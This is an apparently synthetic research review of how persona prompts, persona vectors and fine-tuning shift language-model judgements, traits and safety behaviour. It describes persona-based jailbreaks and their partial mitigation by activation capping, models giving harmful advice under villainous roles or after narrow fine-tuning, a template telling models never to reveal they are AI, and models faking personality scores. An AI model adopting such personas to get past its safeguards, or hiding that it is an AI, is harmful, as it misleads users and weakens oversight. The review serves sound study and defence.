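# Persona conditioning of language models: how assigned personality traits and political identities change their judgements

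## Personas, personality traits and political identities in language models

A persona prompt tells a language model to adopt a character, identity or role, or to predict how someone with that persona would behave. The persona may be defined by a profession, a personality trait, a nationality, a political party or an invented biography. Persona conditioning is the use of such prompts to change a model's output. Researchers measure its effect against a no-persona baseline, which is the same model doing the same task without a persona.

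*Images Amplify Misinformation Sharing in Vision-Language Models* (Plebe, Douglas and colleagues, 2026) compares a model's answers with and without an assigned personality. In one example, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini received a news item from October 2024 in which JD Vance, then running for US vice-president, said that Donald Trump did not lose the 2020 election, a claim the American fact-checking organisation PolitiFact judged false. The prompt describes a user reading posts on a social network and asks how likely that user is to repost this one, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). One version includes, near the top, a short profile of someone "bold and fearless, not easily deterred by risks" and indifferent to social consequences, which represents psychopathy. The other version omits the profile but is otherwise identical, so a consistent difference between the two sets of ratings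 must come from the profile.

This baseline prompt leaves the slot empty but still asks how the user would reply "based on their profile", so the model has to invent a user.

### The default character of an assistant

A language model is a program that predicts what comes next in a text. Developers first train it on a huge collection of books, articles, code and forum threads, a stage called pre-training. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, point out that predicting human writing well requires some model of the humans in it. Their example is a story in which Linda asks an ex-colleague, David, to recommend her for a job that David secretly wants. To continue the story plausibly, the model has to keep track of what each character knows and wants. After enough pre-training, a model can continue a text in the voice of a senator, a teenager or a villain, and pre-training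 does not strongly favour any of them.

Post-training supplies the preference. Developers take dialogues between a user and an "Assistant" and adjust the model until the Assistant's replies are helpful, accurate and harmless. The resulting instruction-tuned assistant carries out a request, where the earlier version might have continued the text with more requests. Marks and colleagues argue that the Assistant is one of many characters the model can produce, and that post-training selects and refines it, though they say they are unsure how complete this account is. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) makes a narrower, practical claim that post-training moves a model towards one region of the space of possible characters but ties it there only loosely.

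A persona prompt exploits that looseness. Every prediction depends on all the text so far, so a description of a narcissist at the top of a conversation changes which continuations are likely further down. The description usually goes in the system prompt, which contains standing instructions that a developer or researcher puts ahead of the conversation. It can also go in a user message, as in the Vance example. Either way, the model's parameters stay the same, and a new conversation without the description starts from the Assistant again.

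### How researchers write a persona

The shortest persona prompt is a one-line identity, such as "You are a Hispanic woman". Researchers often add rules about staying in role. The template in *Persistent Personas?* (2025) names the role, describes it, and instructs the model to speak from the character's experience and never reveal that it is an AI.

In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025) classified the prompts of 47 earlier papers by how they introduce the role and how they convey the demographics. A prompt can introduce the role by direct assignment ("You are..."), in the third person ("Think of..."), or through a mock interview in which the interviewee has already stated her gender or race. It can convey the demographics in plain words, in the category-and-value style of a survey form ("a person of gender 'female'"), or only through a title and surname such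 as "Ms. Garcia". Together, these options give nine ways to prompt for nominally the same person. Lutz and colleagues suspected that an explicit label would evoke stereotypes more readily than a surname would, because stereotypes are found in text about a group as a group.

Personality is harder to describe in one line. Plebe and colleagues built each profile from a list of keywords for the trait, which GPT-4o expanded into a short description of a user. For the broad traits of mainstream personality psychology, they took the keywords from a published, validated list. No such list existed for narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy, so GPT-4o also wrote the keywords for those traits, using the published keywords as examples.

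For demographic personas, the same researchers used a fixed template with slots for age, race, sex and party, which produces users such as an old white woman who "self-identifies as Republican". The template makes personas easy to compare because two of them can differ by one word. But it gives the model very little information about the person, and changing that one word also brings in whatever else the model associates with it.

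Other studies draw personas from large synthetic collections such as PersonaHub, which contains machine-written descriptions of imaginary people. *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues, 2025) used 200,000 of these descriptions to study political identity. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) used the same collection to create simulated participants who play the board game Othello and consult an AI assistant about their moves. Such descriptions are more varied than any template allows, but they are harder to control because any two differ in many ways at once. A researcher interested in politics must also first work out what politics each one implies.

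### Answering as a person and predicting a person

A prompt can ask a model to speak as a persona or to predict what the persona would do. *Understanding Reliability in LLM-based Human Behavior Simulation* (2026) includes both kinds among its prompts for an international survey. One tells the model to "answer as a real person with these traits", and the other asks it to predict the individual's most likely response.

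In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) distinguish three cases. In personalisation, the model has information about the user it is talking to. With a persona, it responds as if it were a person with the given traits. In forecasting, it predicts how such a person would respond. Their example is a 20-year-old American woman and the question of whether she is old enough to drive. The answer should be the same whether the model is talking to her, playing her or describing her, because the question is factual. It is much less obvious that the three answers should agree on questions about religion or the role of government.

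Researchers use "persona" loosely for both role-play and forecasting, and "persona prompt" covers both here, but the difference affects how to interpret the results. Suppose a model predicts that a reckless, impulsive user would repost the claim about the 2020 election. That prediction could be sound, and the same model could call the claim false when asked directly. A high rating is then a prediction about reckless people, and it doesn't show whether the model's own judgement of the facts has changed. If the model answers in the first person as the reckless user, a high rating is more ambiguous, since it could reflect either a faithful performance or a reduced ability to tell true claims from false ones. Plebe and colleagues use only forecasting prompts, asking throughout what "the user" would do.

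### The Big Five and the Dark Triad

Most personality personas come from two schemes that psychologists developed for people. The Big Five are the standard broad traits:

- openness, an appetite for new ideas and experiences;
- conscientiousness, which covers diligence, order and reliability;
- extraversion, or sociability and energy;
- agreeableness, meaning warmth, trust and willingness to cooperate;
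- neuroticism, a tendency to anxiety and unstable moods.

Everyone falls somewhere on each scale. A common measure is the Big Five Inventory, a questionnaire with 44 items.

Paulhus and Williams (2002), in *The Dark Triad of personality*, used the name "Dark Triad" for three socially aversive traits that psychologists had mostly studied separately. Narcissism involves grandiosity, entitlement and a sense of superiority. Machiavellianism is a tendency to manipulate others, and its original questionnaire consisted of statements selected from Machiavelli's books. Psychopathy combines impulsivity and thrill-seeking with low empathy and little anxiety. All three terms are meant in a subclinical sense, so they describe variation among ordinary people, and a high score is not a diagnosis.

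Some psychologists had suggested that narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy were one trait in people outside clinical settings. Paulhus and Williams measured all three in 245 psychology students and found correlations between 0.25 and 0.50, so the traits overlapped considerably but were far from identical. Low agreeableness was the only Big Five trait that all three shared. Narcissism and psychopathy were associated with extraversion and openness, Machiavellianism and psychopathy with low conscientiousness, and only psychopathy with low neuroticism. Paulhus Lab's *Dark Personalities* has since added sadism, which combines the same callousness with a desire to hurt others.

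The questionnaires in the 2002 study had 91 items in total. Psychologists later produced the Short Dark Triad, or SD3, which has 27 statements, nine for each trait. Respondents rate each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). One of the psychopathy items is "I'll say anything to get what I want". The SD3 also distinguishes more clearly between Machiavellianism and psychopathy, the two traits that people most often confuse. Machiavellians plan ahead, build alliances and look after their reputations, whereas psychopaths act on impulse and care little what others think of them. Narcissists want admiration more than material gain. Because the SD3 is short and consists of plain statements, a researcher can give it to a model as easily as to a person.

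The machine-written profiles of Plebe and colleagues fit these definitions rather loosely. Their psychopath is impulsive, as the theory requires, but also moves "with a calculated intensity", which sounds like the Machiavellian. The keywords for narcissism begin with "arrogant" and "self-centered", but the finished profile describes someone "self-assured and confident" who takes pride in achievements. "Fearless" is a keyword for both psychopathy and openness. The researchers acknowledge that the profiles may not convey every trait with the same intensity. They also gave each persona a single dominant trait to see the extremes, although the dark traits tend to occur together in real people. A "narcissism persona" is therefore one particular description of a narcissist, and a model given another description might respond differently.

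### Party labels and the political compass

A partisan persona can be as brief as a party name. In the United States, "Democratic" or "Republican" is meant to capture a person's political allegiance and their likely views on taxes, immigration, religion and other issues. Because the label does not specify those views, a model given the word "Republican" has to infer them from its training text, which includes what Republicans write about themselves and what their opponents write about them. The labels also work poorly in other countries, where politics divides along different lines.

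The Political Compass Test is a questionnaire of political statements that measures beliefs more than membership in a political group. The answers place the respondent on two axes. The economic axis runs from left to right, roughly from public control to free markets, and the social axis runs from libertarian to authoritarian. Two axes can show combinations that a single left-right line would hide, such as support for both generous state spending and strict social order.

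Civelli and colleagues use the test to select personas for later experiments. They have a model answer it in the character of each PersonaHub description, plot the resulting coordinates, and keep the personas at the extremes. The coordinates depend on both the description and the model. They show where the model places an imaginary beekeeper or union organiser, and nobody can check that placement because the person doesn't exist.

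### What personas are for, and when judgements should change

Whether it is a problem that a persona changes a model's judgement depends on the job.

Simulated respondents, persona-conditioned models that stand in for human participants in surveys or experiments, are the clearest case where a persona should change a model's answers. Survey designers can use them to find badly worded questions without the expense of recruiting people. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) addresses this use. *Can Large Language Models Revolutionize Survey Research?* (2026) applies it to disaster preparedness: models predict each person's answers from a demographic profile alone, the designers use the predictions to refine the questionnaire, and the simulated answers stay out of the final data. A simulated Republican who answered exactly like a simulated Democrat would be useless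 for this purpose. The change must also have the right size and direction, which can only be checked against data from real people. Lutz and colleagues add that differences between groups belong in survey answers, where real groups do differ, but that a model has produced a stereotype if it writes every Hispanic woman's self-description around her ethnicity.

A chatbot or news service that knows something about its user can reasonably change its tone, its examples and the topics it offers first, but it should not change its judgement of whether a headline is true. Plebe and colleagues recommend building systems that keep fact-checking separate from any persona. Questions of value are less settled, and Wedgwood and colleagues deliberately take no position on whether a model that learns its user's country should answer them differently.

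When a model labels data for research or for training other systems, people sometimes assign it a range of personas to obtain a range of viewpoints, much as they might recruit a mixed group of human annotators. Disagreement between personas is then worth recording if the question is subjective, such as whether a joke is offensive, but it is just error if the question is factual, such as whether a sentence mentions a city. Content moderation is harder to classify because harm is partly a matter of opinion, but a platform normally promises the same rules to everybody. If a model's moderation decisions depend on an assigned ideology, the platform breaks that promise, even if the model makes no more mistakes overall.

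Developers also assign roles to LLM judges, which are language models that grade or compare outputs, often from other models. The role is meant to set the standard of judgement. A strict editor and an encouraging teacher may fairly give the same essay different marks for style, but both should notice if it gets the date of a battle wrong.

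## How a persona prompt acts inside a model

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next, given the text so far. If $q$ is the question, $c$ the persona text and $y_1, \dots, y_n$ the tokens of the answer, then

$$p(\text{answer} \mid \text{question}, \text{persona}) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p(y_t \mid q, c, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

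The no-persona baseline is the same product without $c$, so the persona can only act by changing these probabilities. Early changes also affect later tokens. If a reply opens with "Who cares if it's true", the tokens after it depend on that opening as well as on the persona.

Many experiments ask for a single letter or number, which leaves one factor to study. In *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) have models choose between answers A and B and record the log odds, $\ln\,(p(A)/p(B))$. They define the persona effect as the difference in log odds between two prompts that differ in one attribute, such as a high or a low tolerance for risk. If the risk-tolerant persona picks A with probability 0.6 and the cautious one with probability 0.4, the log odds are about 0.41 and −0.41, and the effect is about 0.81. Log odds also capture shifts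 that don't change the most likely answer. A move in $p(A)$ from 0.98 to 0.99 counts about as much as a move from 0.50 to 0.67.

Zhou and colleagues measured the effects of 57 persona attributes in seven pairs of open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, comparing each model before and after further training. The average persona effect after training was between 0.76 and 4.96 times its earlier size, depending on the pair. In OLMo-3, fine-tuning on example answers strengthened the effect for 157 of 171 combinations of attribute and task, but weakened the effect of gender in all three tasks. The same persona prompt can therefore have a different effect in a new version of a model.

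### From the persona word to the answer

The model represents each token as an activation, a long list of numbers that successive layers revise. Attention layers bring in information from earlier tokens. Between them, multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) process each token's activation separately. The last token's final activation determines the probabilities for the next token. To affect the output, a persona word must therefore change the activation at its own position and then, through attention, the activations at later positions.

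Poonia and Jain (2025), in *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching*, traced the effect of a single persona word through Llama 3.2 1B, a small Meta model with 16 layers. Their prompts assigned identities such as "good student" or "Asian student" before multiple-choice exam questions, so the personas differed by only one token. They selected questions that the model answered correctly as one persona and wrongly as the other. Then they ran the model with the persona that failed, but replaced one component's output with its output from the persona that succeeded. If this shifted the model back toward the correct answer, that component carried some of the persona's influence.

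The MLPs in layers 1 to 3 and the attention in layers 9 to 11 mattered most. Overwriting the first MLP's output at the persona word alone had nearly as much effect as overwriting it at every position. But the early MLPs had no direct effect on the answer, so they must act through later layers. Poonia and Jain conclude that the early layers turn the word into a richer representation, which the middle attention layers use to choose an answer. Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 2.5 1.5B showed similar patterns with some additions. All three models are very small. The persona effect was also very small, with the average probability of the correct answer differing by only 0.0027 between positive and negative descriptions of the student. The tracing explains answers that changed with one word, which may be a small share of the exam.

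The effect of a persona prompt on a model's activations is easy to compute, even when the prompt is long. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) let a model write a response under a persona prompt, feed the same response through the model without the prompt, and subtract one set of activations from the other. The difference is large at some tokens and close to zero at others, so the strength of the prompt's effect varies within a reply.

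### Persona vectors

Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025 as a way to find the direction in which a trait moves a model's activations. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out their method. It starts from a trait's name and a short description, such as "excessive agreeableness and flattery" for sycophancy. A capable model writes pairs of system prompts, one to elicit the trait and one to suppress it. The target model then answers questions under both. For each response, researchers average the activations over its tokens at a chosen layer. They average again over all the responses that show the trait, which gives the mean $\mathbf{m}_{\text{with}}$, and over all those that do not, which gives $\mathbf{m}_{\text{without}}$. The persona vector is the difference:

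$$\mathbf{v} = \mathbf{m}_{\text{with}} - \mathbf{m}_{\text{without}}.$$

Heyman and Vandeputte, who reuse the method, collect 1,000 responses meant to show a trait and 1,000 meant to suppress it. For each set, they sample ten responses to every combination of 20 questions and five system prompts. An LLM judge removes responses that are incoherent or fail to show or suppress the trait as intended. Because both sets answer the same questions, their subject matter largely cancels out in the subtraction.

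To monitor the trait, researchers project a new activation $\mathbf{h}$ onto the vector. To steer, meaning to change behaviour by altering activations while the model runs, they add a multiple of the vector:

$$s = \frac{\mathbf{h} \cdot \mathbf{v}}{\lVert \mathbf{v} \rVert}, \qquad \mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \alpha \mathbf{v}.$$

Suppose activations had only two numbers. Two flattering responses have activations (3, 5) and (5, 5), with mean (4, 5). Two plain ones have (0, 1) and (2, 1), with mean (1, 1). The persona vector is the difference between the means, (3, 4), and its length is 5. The flattering mean projects to (4×3 + 5×4)/5 = 6.4 and the plain mean to 1.4. A new activation of (2, 1) projects to 2.0, near the plain mean, so the monitor predicts little flattery. Steering with $\alpha = 0.5$ moves this activation to (3.5, 3), which projects to 4.5. Steering with $\alpha = 1$ moves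 it to (5, 5), which projects to 7.0, beyond the flattering mean. A negative $\alpha$ moves it in the opposite direction.

Lambert reports that the monitoring projection at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything, predicts how strongly the trait will appear in the reply. He describes a model steered towards "evil" whose advice becomes slightly less ethical at $\alpha = 0.5$ and enthusiastically harmful at 2.5. He also describes work by Feng and colleagues, who extracted vectors for the two poles of each Big Five trait. For nine of the ten vectors, measured personality scores rose almost linearly with $\alpha$. Adding the "inventive" and "outgoing" vectors together had a less even effect, raising extraversion by 1.13 points but openness by only 0.20.

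The same $\alpha$ can steer one model more strongly than another, because vectors from different models can have different lengths. *Persona Matters* (2026), which applies steering to the writing and scoring of short student answers, fixes $\alpha$ at 2 for every model without rescaling the vectors. *Persona Dosing* (2026) calibrates the strength against the behaviour it produces, which lets a user request an intermediate average level of a trait.

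### Steering compared with prompting

Heyman and Vandeputte compared persona prompts with several forms of steering on three traits: evil, sycophancy and hallucination (inventing facts). Strong steering garbles text, so they chose a strength that kept steered replies as coherent as prompted ones. An LLM judge scored how clearly each reply showed the trait, on a scale up to 100.

| Method | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
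|---|---|---|---|
| Persona prompt | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |
| Persona vector added at one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| Steering trained to imitate the prompt, constant strength, all layers | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| Steering trained to imitate the prompt, strength varies by token, all layers | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |

The plain persona vector was much weaker than the prompt. Varying the steering strength from token to token helped considerably when steering at one layer, but made little difference when steering at all of them. Most of the gap therefore seems to come from how researchers find the vector and how many layers they alter. Steering with a plain persona vector remains common, and *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) uses it on Qwen2.5-14B in its unsafe-persona experiments. Results from this method shouldn't be substituted for results from prompting.

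### The Assistant Axis and activation capping

While a persona vector isolates one trait, Lu and colleagues mapped whole characters for *The Assistant Axis*, using three open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They listed 275 roles, from debugger and lawyer to ghost and hive, and gave each role five system prompts. Under each prompt, the models answered 240 questions, such as "How do you view people who take credit for others' work?", giving 1,200 responses per role. An LLM judge discarded responses that did not play the part, and the researchers averaged the activations over the rest to get the role vector. Many roles yielded two vectors, one from responses fully in character and one from responses in which the model still identified itself as an AI.

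Lu and colleagues then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. In all three models, the main direction ran from fantastical or theatrical characters, such as bard and ghost, to roles such as evaluator, reviewer and consultant. The default Assistant lay almost at the consultant end of this direction and nearer the middle of the others. The team therefore defined the Assistant Axis as the average default activation minus the average of the fully in-character role vectors.

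In Gemma and Llama, the narcissist was among the five roles least similar to the Assistant. A narcissist prompt may therefore both add narcissism and remove some of the Assistant's caution. Lu and colleagues assigned a role in one turn of a conversation and made a harmful request in the next. Roles farther from the Assistant tended to give harmful answers more often, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. The role's character also mattered, since the demon gave more harmful answers than the angel even though both were about equally far from the Assistant.

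A model can also move along the axis when nobody has assigned it a persona. Lu and colleagues had other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. Coding and writing help kept the three models close to the Assistant, while therapy-like conversations and discussions of AI consciousness moved them away from it. The latest user message explained 53 to 77% of the variation in a model's position. In one conversation, a prompt told Qwen to play a broker of insider information. A series of ordinary how-to questions brought it back towards the Assistant, and it then refused to help with a fake passport in half of the repeated runs. A persona assigned at the start of a long experiment may weaken in the same way if the tasks are practical.

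The stability of coding conversations may not extend to much longer sessions. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 newer models from ten organisations in long coding sessions and found substantial drift in some. Some models drifted almost at once, others after tens of steps, and one hardly at all.

To counter drift, Lu and colleagues propose activation capping, which sets a floor under the projection on the Assistant Axis. With $\mathbf{v}$ now a vector of length 1 along the axis and $\tau$ the floor, the rule is

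$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} - \mathbf{v}\,\min(\mathbf{h}\cdot\mathbf{v} - \tau,\ 0).$$

Suppose the Assistant Axis is the direction from the earlier example, rescaled to (0.6, 0.8), and the floor is 3. The activation (4, 5) projects to 6.4, which is above the floor, so the minimum in the formula is zero and nothing changes. The activation (2, 1) projects to 2, which is 1 too low, so the rule adds 1 × (0.6, 0.8). The result, (2.6, 1.8), projects to exactly 3. Capping changes only activations that project below the floor, whereas ordinary steering would have pushed both by the same amount.

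Lu and colleagues tested the method on 1,100 persona-based jailbreaks, prompts that assign a character likely to comply with a harmful request. Without capping, these prompts produced harmful answers 65 to 89% of the time across the three models, compared with 0.5 to 4.5% for the same requests without a persona. Capping eight of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80 reduced harmful answers by nearly 60%. It caused no overall loss on four tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence, and some settings slightly improved the scores. The researchers chose the layers and the floor for the best trade-off on these evaluations, so the benefit might be smaller on new prompts. Even with a 60% cut, roughly a quarter to a third of the jailbreaks would still succeed. None of the three was a frontier model, and the tests did not cover models in a reasoning mode.

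### Persona features after narrow fine-tuning

Fine-tuning, which is further training on a small dataset, changes a model's parameters, but it can bring out a character much as a prompt does. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-4o on thousands of wrong answers in a single field, such as health or car maintenance. The model then behaved badly well outside that field. One version trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when a user asked for quick ways to make money.

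To find out what had changed, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks each activation down into a few features from a set of 2.1 million. One feature, which they call the "toxic persona", had the most control over the bad behaviour. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced malicious answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned versions suppressed them. In ordinary text, the feature is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, and it also responds to jailbreaks that assign a persona. Training on just 120 examples of secure code almost eliminated the bad behaviour of a model that had learned to write insecure code.

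Steering GPT-4o with the toxic persona feature made it recommend more illegal acts but did not make it state more falsehoods. Steering it with a feature for sarcasm and satire did increase factual errors.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar features in four open-weight models and traced them to web documents. Stories about villains and domination recurred among these documents.

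### A simulated character or associated words

A short persona prompt may change a model's ratings because the model simulates a character, as Marks and colleagues propose. In this account, the model uses the prompt as evidence about who is speaking, fills in the rest of that person from what it has learned about people in text, and answers based on the whole character. A simpler explanation is that words in the prompt raise the probability of whatever tends to accompany them in the training text, without the model simulating a character. For example, "fearless" might favour "strongly agree" on any question about taking action.

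The two explanations make different predictions for the psychopathy profile and the post about the 2020 election. If the model simulates a psychopath, the character should be disagreeable even if the profile never mentions it, since people with psychopathy tend to be disagreeable. The character should stay the same when the profile is paraphrased, and should repost something provocative more readily than something dull. If the model is responding to word associations, rewording the profile should change the effect, and ratings should rise for provocative and dull posts alike.

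Much of the evidence for simulation comes from fine-tuning. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model learned to use archaic names for birds and then stated that the United States has 38 states. The bird names and the claim share no vocabulary, but a nineteenth-century author would produce both. They also point out that a model trained to write insecure code stays generally well behaved if the training requests explicitly ask for insecure code. The code is the same whether or not it was requested, but writing it on request doesn't imply that the writer has bad character. The toxic persona feature also fits the simulation account, because the tokens that activate it have no obvious connection with toxicity.

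Prompting experiments offer weaker support. When Poonia and Jain swapped activations between "good student" and "sharp student", very little changed, so the model was responding to meaning and not just to a particular word. But this rules out only the simplest form of word association, because the model could link both words to correct answers without simulating a student.

Paraphrasing the prompt tests the simulation account more directly, and the results support it less well. Zhou and colleagues measured how strongly each attribute moved a model's answers under one wording, then used those measurements to predict its effects under another. In all six models tested this way, estimates made from the new wording gave better predictions. Changing the examples in the prompt, or the country it mentioned, often worsened the predictions less than rewording did. Lutz and colleagues found that personas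 introduced through a surname and a mock interview produced fewer stereotyped words than explicit labels for the same groups.

These results don't refute simulation, because two wordings rarely carry exactly the same information. "Ms. Garcia" is weaker evidence of ethnicity than "a Hispanic woman", and some of the rewordings by Zhou and colleagues also changed the perspective from which the model answered. But a stable character ought to behave more consistently than many personas do. *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026) reports how consistent a persona's writing style was across three self-introductions. The averages for seven models ranged from 0.22 to 0.51, where 1 is perfect consistency.

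This evidence suggests that models have general representations of characters, but that persona prompts activate them unreliably and with a strength that depends on the wording. An experiment that uses only one wording per persona therefore can't separate the effect of the character from the effect of the wording.

The prompted character does not fully replace the Assistant. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) compared three situations in Gemma 3 4B: the default Assistant, an assigned persona such as an English teacher or a dog, and a character in a story that the model writes. They discarded features that disappeared when "You are" was changed to "You're" or "Respond as". This removed some effects of literal wording, but not those of the persona's description. Among the remaining features, the assigned personas kept a core set associated with the Assistant,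 while story characters had none of that set by the middle layers. A model told to be a narcissist may judge a headline differently from a narcissist in a story it writes, because some of the Assistant's features are still active.

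## How the effect of a persona is measured

If a model rates headlines the same way with and without a narcissist profile, narcissism may not affect how it judges news, or the profile may not have made the model narcissistic. Researchers can't tell which from the ratings alone. Psychologists have the same problem when they try to make volunteers anxious before a task, so they add a manipulation check, a separate test of whether they produced the intended state. Persona experiments need such a check because the effect of a persona prompt depends so much on its wording.

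If the check succeeds and the ratings change, the change can still have more than one explanation. A model that shares more false headlines under a persona may have become worse at telling true headlines from false ones, or it may share more headlines of both kinds.

### Ways to check for a trait

Psychologists learn about someone's personality by asking them, asking people who know them, or watching what they do. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (Zhao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) applies the same division to AI, distinguishing self-reports, informant reports and behavioural data.

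The easiest check is a self-report. The researcher gives the model a questionnaire such as the SD3 with and without the persona prompt, then compares the scores. For a behavioural check, the researcher puts the model in a situation where the trait ought to show, such as a gamble for an impulsive persona. For an informant report, a second model or a human reader rates how narcissistic the replies seem.

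The check that a prompt produced the intended trait has to measure something other than the outcome. If a researcher counted a readiness to repost outrageous claims as proof of psychopathy, it would be circular to then report that psychopathy makes a model repost them. The check should also cover traits that the prompt was not meant to change. If a psychopathy profile raises narcissism just as much, the results can't support a conclusion about psychopathy in particular.

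### How steady questionnaire scores are

In *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements* (AAAI 2026), Tosato, Helbling and colleagues measured how far personality scores move when the persona stays the same. Using their framework, PERSIST, they collected more than two million answers from 25 open models with 1 to 685 billion parameters. They gave each model the Big Five Inventory and the SD3 up to 250 times, shuffling the questions each time. The model answered one question at a time and could see its earlier answers. Most tests used a temperature of zero, which minimises the randomness in how a model picks its next token.

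They then calculated the standard deviation of each question's answers across runs. Larger models gave more consistent answers, but even those with more than 400 billion parameters had standard deviations above 0.3 on the five-point scale. A model that answers 4 nine times out of ten and 3 the rest of the time has a standard deviation of 0.3. An SD3 trait score averages nine questions, so if the answers varied independently, the trait score would have a standard deviation of only about 0.1. The answers are probably not independent, because earlier ones stay in the model's context and can influence later ones. A two-point rise in psychopathy would still be much larger than this variation, but a rise of 0.2 from a single run could easily be noise.

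The team also had a model write 100 paraphrases of each question, which two researchers checked. In the four models with more than 50 billion parameters, paraphrasing made the answers vary more than reordering did. In the 19 smaller models, it made no significant difference. When models could see their earlier answers, the small ones became much less consistent and the four large ones became more consistent. A large model may simply be matching its earlier answers. If so, consistent answers within one conversation don't mean that a new conversation would produce the same profile.

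Written-out reasoning generally made answers more variable too, including in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1, which were included only in this test. The GPT-OSS and Qwen3 models assigned higher probabilities to their answers when they reasoned, even though those answers varied more between runs. High token probabilities are therefore poor evidence of a stable persona.

Tosato and colleagues rewrote the questions to suit a language model, for example replacing "I'll say anything to get what I want" with "Truth is secondary to reaching a goal", but found about as much variation as before.

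The questionnaires are still useful as manipulation checks. Personas based on psychiatric criteria for antisocial personality and schizophrenia clearly raised scores on the dark traits, while teacher and Buddhist monk personas lowered them. Answers also varied more with the schizophrenia persona than with the ordinary assistant, and less with the monk. Researchers comparing personas therefore need to run each one repeatedly, in fresh conversations and with several question orders and wordings.

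### Scores when something is at stake

People change their answers to personality tests when they want a job or a lighter sentence. Popa, Cola and colleagues (2026), in *Faking Good and Faking Bad in LLMs*, tested seven models for this tendency: DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-4.1, Gemma 3 27B, Grok 4.3, Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large 3 and Qwen 2.5 72B. They used TRAIT, a test with about 1,000 everyday situations for each Dark Triad trait. Each situation has four possible responses, two typical of someone high in the trait and two of someone low in it. The score is the percentage of high-trait choices.

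The baseline prompt stated that the model's answers were private and that none were right or wrong. One "fake good" prompt presented the test as part of a job application at a psychological treatment centre, and the other as part of a court's review of whether the respondent was ready to return to society. One "fake bad" prompt described a leadership post that involved decisions harmful to employees, and the other a forensic evaluation in which signs of impairment might lead to treatment instead of punishment. None of these prompts specified how the model should answer.

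Most models still scored lower on Machiavellianism and narcissism under the fake-good prompts and higher under the fake-bad ones, especially in the job settings. Psychopathy scores changed less consistently. Several were already close to zero, so they had little room to fall.

In another experiment, the researchers explicitly told the models to appear ruthless to an employer or severely impaired to a court. In the job setting, scores for Machiavellianism and narcissism rose by more than 70 percentage points in most models.

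These results limit what a questionnaire can establish about a persona. Scores changed even though the first set of prompts never mentioned the respondent's character, so a profile measured with a questionnaire alone may not carry over to a social network feed or a courtroom. The 70-point rises also show that a model can easily produce a high score on request. If the persona prompt describes someone as manipulative and the questionnaire items are about manipulation, the model can score high by rewording the prompt.

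Refusals can also distort a trait score. Under the explicit instructions, GPT-4.1 left between 37.4% and 61.1% of its answers missing or filtered in the worst-affected conditions, but the answers it did give showed some of the largest increases. Suppose a model skips 50 of 100 questions and makes the high-trait choice in 45 of the rest. Its score is 90%, but if it had answered all 100 questions, its score could have been anywhere between 45% and 95%. A trait score should therefore be reported with the proportion of missing answers.

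### Reported traits and behaviour

Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, tested whether a persona that changes a model's questionnaire answers also changes its behaviour. They gave an agreeable persona to 12 instruction-tuned models, ranging from Llama 3.2 3B to GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In the behavioural test, each model answered a moral dilemma, then saw it again with a user's conflicting opinion. Switching to the user's side counted as sycophancy, which an agreeable character should show more often.

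The researchers then used a regression to test how well each measure predicted whether the persona was present. Self-reported agreeableness had coefficients between 3.6 and 4.4, depending on how they worded the persona. A coefficient of 4 means each additional standard deviation of self-reported agreeableness multiplies the odds that the persona was present by about 55. The coefficients for sycophancy ranged from −0.05 to 0.32, and the largest multiplies the odds by less than 1.4.

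A persona with strong self-control likewise raised self-reported self-regulation but had no detectable effect on risk-taking in a card game. It also raised conscientiousness (coefficients of 4.2 to 4.8) more than it raised self-regulation (2.2 to 2.9). Measuring only self-regulation would have missed this larger effect.

Han and colleagues tested each persona on only one behaviour, so they did not show that personas do not affect behaviour in general. The role-play experiments behind the Assistant Axis found large differences in how often characters gave harmful answers. The traits Han and colleagues tested, agreeableness and self-control, are also not dark traits, and the gap between questionnaire scores and behaviour may differ in models steered towards the Dark Triad. But a high questionnaire score was not enough to predict how the models they tested would behave.

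Models' self-descriptions might fail to match their behaviour partly because human questionnaires ask about things that chatbots never do. To rule this out, Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote 300 items about chatbot habits such as refusing harmless requests and adding disclaimers. Each of the 25 models answered every item 30 times, and 151 people rated samples of the models' ordinary replies. The average correlation between the models' self-descriptions and the human ratings was 0.09. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as much less guarded than the average model, but people rated it as slightly more guarded than average.

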